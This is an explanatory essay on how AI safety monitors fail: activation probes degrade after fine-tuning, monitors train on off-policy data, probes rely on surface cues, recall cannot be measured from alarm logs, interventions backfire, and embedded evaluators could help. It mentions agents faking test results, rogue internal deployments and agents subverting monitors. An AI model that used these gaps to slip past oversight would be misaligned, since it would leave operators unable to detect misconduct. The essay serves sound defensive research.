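Suppose a model's activations have two entries, and harmful prompts produce (2, 0) while harmless ones produce (0, 0). A probe that reads the first entry separates them. If an update to the model moves the same information to the second entry, harmful prompts will produce (0, 2). The activations still differ between the two kinds of prompt, but the probe gives both a score of 0, so it stops flagging harmful prompts without producing an error.

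Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often something like this happens by training linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, freezing the probes, and testing them again after various updates to the models. Some updates quantised the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely so that it takes fewer resources to run. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. An operator can keep the extra weights separate or merge them into the model. QLoRA trains the extra weights on top of a quantised model.

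The study covered twelve updates, four monitoring targets, six layers and five versions of each probe, for a total of 2,520 comparisons.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three types | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

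Quantisation is designed to preserve the model's behaviour and apparently changes its activations little, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint. Results were nearly identical whether the LoRA adapter was kept separate or merged into the model's weights, which suggests that the weight change itself harms the monitor, regardless of how the operator serves the model.

How often probes got worse also depended on what they detected. Averaged over all the updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes situations, and 8% for probes that tell unsafe prompts from similar safe ones. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may partly explain why the personal-information probes did worst.

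The fall in AUROC understates the problem for an operator who can tolerate few false alarms. The probes for harmful prompts lost a median of only 0.024 in AUROC, but their recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

These percentages are less certain than 2,520 comparisons would suggest, because many of them share a model, an update and a target. Both models are small, and all four targets are properties of the prompt rather than the model's conduct. In a check with only 12 comparisons, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the model's response and by 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. If that pattern holds more widely, monitors for misconduct by the model would degrade faster than monitors for misuse by users.

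The information usually survives the update. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Retraining requires labelled examples, though, so Duan also tested a repair that doesn't. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and learns a grid of numbers, A, that converts the new activations back into the old ones:

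A·h_new ≈ h_old

The frozen probe then computes w·(A·h_new) + b. In the two-entry example, A would swap the entries, so (0, 2) would become (2, 0) and the probe would work again.

In a separate set of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUROC or ended above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but recovery was often nearly complete. For example, AUROC for personal information was 0.855 before the updates and between 0.853 and 0.861 after repair. When Duan shuffled the activations so that the pairs no longer matched, the repair failed, as expected.

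The operator would need to recalibrate the threshold, because the same AUROC doesn't guarantee the same false-positive rate at the old threshold. The repair also relies on the old model being a good reference. If the update introduces a new bad behavior, the old activations may contain nothing that corresponds to it. The method was tested only on updates that keep the model's architecture, so it may not work for transferring a probe to a new generation of models.

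Duan recommends retesting monitors after any fine-tuning. Duan also trained a predictor and treats it as a way to decide which monitors to test first, not as a substitute for testing. It uses information available before the update takes effect, such as the probe's original accuracy and the layer it reads. It ranked probes by expected damage better than simple averages of past results did, even for a family of updates absent from its training data, but its advantage was slight for a model absent from that data.

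### Examples the model didn't write

Even if the model hasn't changed, a monitor can also fail when its training examples differ from live traffic. Real misconduct is rare, so another model or a researcher writes many of the examples, and the monitored model only reads them. Researchers call such text off-policy.

A probe trained partly on another model's text can fail on the monitored model's own text because the two models choose different words. Only the wording matters, since the same text produces the same activations whoever wrote it. Suppose every faked test report in a training set came from another model, and every honest one from the monitored model. A probe could separate them perfectly by detecting unfamiliar phrasing. In use, the monitored model writes all the reports, so that probe would score the faked ones as honest.

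Taking both kinds of report from the same author removes that clue, but the examples may still be unrealistic. A researcher may insert a lie where the model would have told the truth, with no earlier text that would lead it to lie. A probe trained on such examples may learn to recognise false statements but not the reasoning that comes before them.

Off-policy examples can still work, as they did for the sleeper-agent probe, though the sleeper training may have made that probe's task unusually easy. They are mostly not a problem for a probe that reads only users' prompts, because the monitored model never writes those. Good results at detecting misuse by users are therefore little evidence that off-policy examples are good enough for detecting misconduct by the model.

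An operator with only a few dozen cases of the model's own misconduct is probably better off keeping them for testing than adding them to the training set. The operator could then at least check whether a probe built from text the model didn't write also works on the model's own output.

### When the wording of the traffic changes

A probe that relies on surface cues can pass every test on data from its training source. Suppose a probe for cyberattack requests relies almost entirely on the word "exploit", which appears in 90% of the harmful training prompts and 5% of the harmless ones. On new prompts from the same source, its recall is about 90% and its false-positive rate about 5%. The service then signs up several security companies, whose staff use the word in 40% of their harmless prompts. The false-positive rate for these customers rises to about 40%, although neither the model nor the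 probe has changed. If other users describe attacks in different words, recall falls too.

One way to check for this problem is to train a simple word-counting classifier on the same examples as the probe. If it does nearly as well, the test set provides little evidence that the probe has learned more than word counts. Another way is to change the suspected word while keeping the meaning the same. McKenzie and colleagues' probe stopped flagging a question about emergency exit doors when the word "emergency" was missing, and this kind of test can find such faults before customers encounter them.

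Traffic can also change in other ways. For example, the simpler Gemini probes failed when its length changed. Optimisation pressure, such as from training a model on a monitor's outputs, can also change what the model's activations show.

### Counting the breakdowns nobody flagged

In a laboratory test, researchers know which cases are bad, so they can calculate the monitor's recall, the share of breakdowns it catches. After deployment, reviewers check the sessions that set off an alarm, so the operator learns how many alarms were correct. Breakdowns that set off no alarm usually go unseen, so the operator can't calculate recall. Suppose reviewers confirm eight breakdowns among a week's alarms. The monitor's recall is 80% if it missed two others and 1% if it missed 792, but the alarm log would be the same in both cases.

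This makes reassuring reports hard to interpret. OpenAI wrote in July that it had not observed any serious circumvention of its safeguards since it restored access to the long-running model several weeks earlier. There may have been none, or the monitor may have missed some. The uncertainty also affects how developers judge the model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of internal deployment as one way the company measures alignment. If alarms become rarer after an update, the model may be behaving better, or the probe may be out of date.

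The usual remedy is to review a random sample of the sessions that set off no alarm. Suppose reviewers read 50,000 of them and find nothing wrong. The formula that gave the number of harmless cases a threshold needs also applies here. Solved for the rate instead, it gives the highest share of bad sessions, q, that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

q ≈ 3 / 50,000 = 6 per 100,000

In a million sessions, that would be about 60 missed breakdowns. With eight caught, recall could be as low as 12%. At five minutes per session, the audit would take more than 4,000 hours, and the operator still couldn't tell an excellent monitor from a very poor one. To show that recall was at least 80%, the operator would have to rule out more than two missed breakdowns per million sessions. That would require an audit of about 1.5 million sessions that found no missed breakdowns, and the service handles fewer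 sessions than that in a week.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every breakdown they read. If they recognise only a share s, the limit becomes 3/(50,000 × s). With s at 50%, it doubles to 12 per 100,000. An operator can estimate s by planting known breakdowns among the sessions, but reviewers may be worse at recognising kinds of breakdown that the operator didn't plant.

People can't read that many long agent sessions, so language models would have to do much of the reviewing. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, a hack involving a swarm of AI agents. METR spent about $400,000 using AI to read the agents' roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and expressed doubts in its report about whether the results were reliable. METR already knew that something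 had gone wrong. In a random audit, a language model would have to find a rare failure without knowing that one had occurred, and it might miss the same cases as the model-based reviewer in the monitoring system.

An operator can make an audit more efficient by reviewing a larger share of the sessions that scored just below the threshold. Suppose reviewers read 10% of those and 1% of the lower-scoring sessions, and find two breakdowns in the first group and one in the second. Each breakdown in the first group represents about ten, and the one in the second about 100, so the estimate is 120 missed breakdowns. This works well if most missed breakdowns score near the threshold. A failure unlike anything in the probe's training data might score close to zero, so the operator has to keep sampling low-scoring sessions too.

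Users' reactions can provide some of the missing labels. OpenAI has described using reasoning models to search real conversations for signs, sometimes subtle ones, that the model has failed the user. If this method found 15 breakdowns and the probe had flagged ten of them, the probe's recall would be about 67% on breakdowns that users react to. It could be far lower on the others. For example, if an agent works alone for hours and then fakes a test result, the user may not notice and may simply thank it.

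### When acting on an accurate prediction does harm

A monitor that stays accurate after deployment can still make outcomes worse, depending on how the system responds to its alarms. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict from an agent's text record whether the agent would fail its task. The model's AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to what the agent read, up to three times per task.

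The researchers tried both responses, each with and without an adjustment that made the predicted probabilities less overconfident. The table gives each agent's success rate on its own and with the best of these four versions. HotPotQA questions require combining several facts, and ALFWorld contains simulated household tasks, which the agents usually failed.

| Agent | HotPotQA, alone | HotPotQA, best intervention | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, best intervention |
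|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

To explain this, Vasudev and colleagues use three quantities. Let p be the share of tasks that would fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful tasks that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

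pr − (1 − p)d

which is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks, p was about 0.89, r was 0.12 and d was 0.56. The formula gives a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. Intervention ruined more than half of the tasks that would have succeeded, but there were very few of those to ruin. If the agent had failed only half the time, with r and d unchanged, the same policy would have cost it 22 points.

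Predicting failures more accurately would reduce needless interruptions, but it can't make an agent recover well from a necessary one. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction would have raised success rates by at most 4 to 8 points. A 14-billion-parameter model predicted failure no better than the original 0.6-billion-parameter model, probably because the training data covered too few kinds of task. The researchers recommend running about 50 tasks with and without intervention before deploying the intervention.

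This is indirect evidence about activation monitors and misalignment, because the predictor read text and the failures were ordinary ones. Missed failures and false alarms also have different consequences when the failure is misconduct. Suppose ten of a million sessions contain a breakdown, and a monitor with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate stops every session it flags. It prevents eight breakdowns and interrupts about 1,000 harmless sessions, which is worthwhile if preventing one breakdown justifies at least 125 interruptions. It probably does when the breakdown would delete a customer database, but not when it would produce a slightly misleading progress report.

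A milder response can reduce the harm from each false alarm. The monitor that OpenAI built for its long-running model can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. This relies on the user checking the session properly, which may become less likely after repeated false alarms.

Stopping an agent before it does anything wrong also removes evidence about whether the monitor was right, because nobody sees what the agent would have done. An operator could recover some of that evidence by rerunning a sample of stopped sessions to completion in an isolated copy of the environment.

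### Checks by outside evaluators

Developers have an incentive to judge their own monitors generously, while outsiders usually can't see the activations, the internal traffic or the alarms. Apollo Research proposes embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its safety claims. Apollo has announced a pilot with OpenAI, so it has a stake in the idea.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, set out six claims for evaluators to test. Among them are that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses its agents internally, that they would detect a rogue internal deployment, and that the monitors themselves are trusted. A rogue internal deployment means, roughly, that agents are running inside the company outside its control. The proposal leaves aside sandboxes and blocking, and concentrates on whether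 anyone would notice an agent subverting a monitor and disclose the incident properly.

Coverage is probably the easiest of these to check. Evaluators can compare a list of where agents run with a list of the sessions that reached the monitor. METR and Redwood Research each needed only one researcher on site for three weeks to produce their estimates for OpenAI.

A monitor is harder to trust when developers build it from their own internal models, as they often do, because it could share the faults it is supposed to detect. A linear probe has no aims of its own, so evaluators would instead need to know where its training examples came from, when someone last tested it, and whether the developer has fine-tuned the monitored model since.

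The claim that monitors would detect a rogue deployment is the hardest to establish, because such a deployment may never have happened. Evaluators can simulate breakdowns that the monitor's builders haven't seen and count how many the monitor catches. This is better than letting the developer choose its own test cases, but it measures recall only on failures someone thought to simulate.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that developers must be able to say confidently that their models never tried to subvert the company's own alignment and control mechanisms during internal deployment. A random audit can't support a claim that strong. If a company's agents had run ten million sessions, an audit of 50,000 that found no attempts would still be consistent with about 600 attempts overall. The claim therefore depends heavily on another claim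 in the proposal, that the developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

Embedded evaluators could still improve the evidence considerably. They could draw the audit sample themselves, add test cases without telling the team that runs the monitor, and decide independently how serious the missed cases were. Apollo Research argues that they need persistent access as well as deep access. Duan's results support this, since a probe that passed an inspection could be useless after one more round of fine-tuning.
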